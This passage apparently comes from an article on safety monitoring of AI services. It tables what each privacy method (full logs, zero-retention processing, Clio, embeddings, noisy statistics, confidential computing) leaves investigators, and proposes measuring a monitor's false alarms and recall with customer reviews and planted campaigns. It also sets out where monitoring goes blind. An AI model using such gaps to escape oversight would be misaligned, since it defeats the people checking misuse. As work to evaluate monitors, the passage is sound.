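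### What remains when something goes wrong

These methods can be combined, but each leaves an investigator with something different:

| Method | What the service stores | Who can read it | What an investigator has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 30-day logs | Full text, held by the provider | Approved staff | The whole conversation |
| Private Safety Processing with zero data retention | Selected text, held by the customer; signals, held by OpenAI | The customer and OpenAI's software | A category and severity, plus whatever the customer shares |
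| Clio | Conversations and descriptions of clusters | Analysts read the descriptions | The original conversations, until the provider deletes them |
| Embeddings alone | Lists of numbers | Anyone who can invert or search them | Approximate text, with no proof of the exact words |
| Differentially private statistics | Noisy totals | Anyone who receives the report | Nothing about one person |
| Confidential computing | Whatever the approved software keeps | The approved software, unless the hardware fails | Whatever the software may release |

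Full logs are the easiest to learn from. Staff can read a sample of flagged conversations to estimate what share of flags are correct, and when they discover a new kind of misuse, they can search old conversations for earlier cases. If only embeddings are kept, a reviewer checking a flag may have only a rough reconstruction of the conversation to read. Noisy totals might show that flags have doubled, but not whether attackers or false alarms caused the increase.

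Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI would learn about false alarms mainly from appeals. Appeals are a poor sample, because a large bank has lawyers who will appeal, while a small developer may change provider. OpenAI could ask customers to review a random selection of alerts and report how many were correct. If 20% of alerts were correct, 400 reviews would give an estimate with a standard error of 2 percentage points. Dishonest customers would misreport their own alerts, so the reviews would be a better measure of how often the system flags honest businesses than of how often it catches dishonest ones.

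Missed misuse is harder to notice, because nobody appeals when the system fails to raise an alert. A provider could plant simulated campaigns in accounts it controls and count how many the system detects. This would expose no customer's text, and outside auditors could design the campaigns so that the monitor's developers didn't know what to expect. If the system caught 40 of 50, its estimated recall would be 80%, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points. The estimate would apply only to campaigns like the planted ones, but neither company has yet published any recall figure for a working service.
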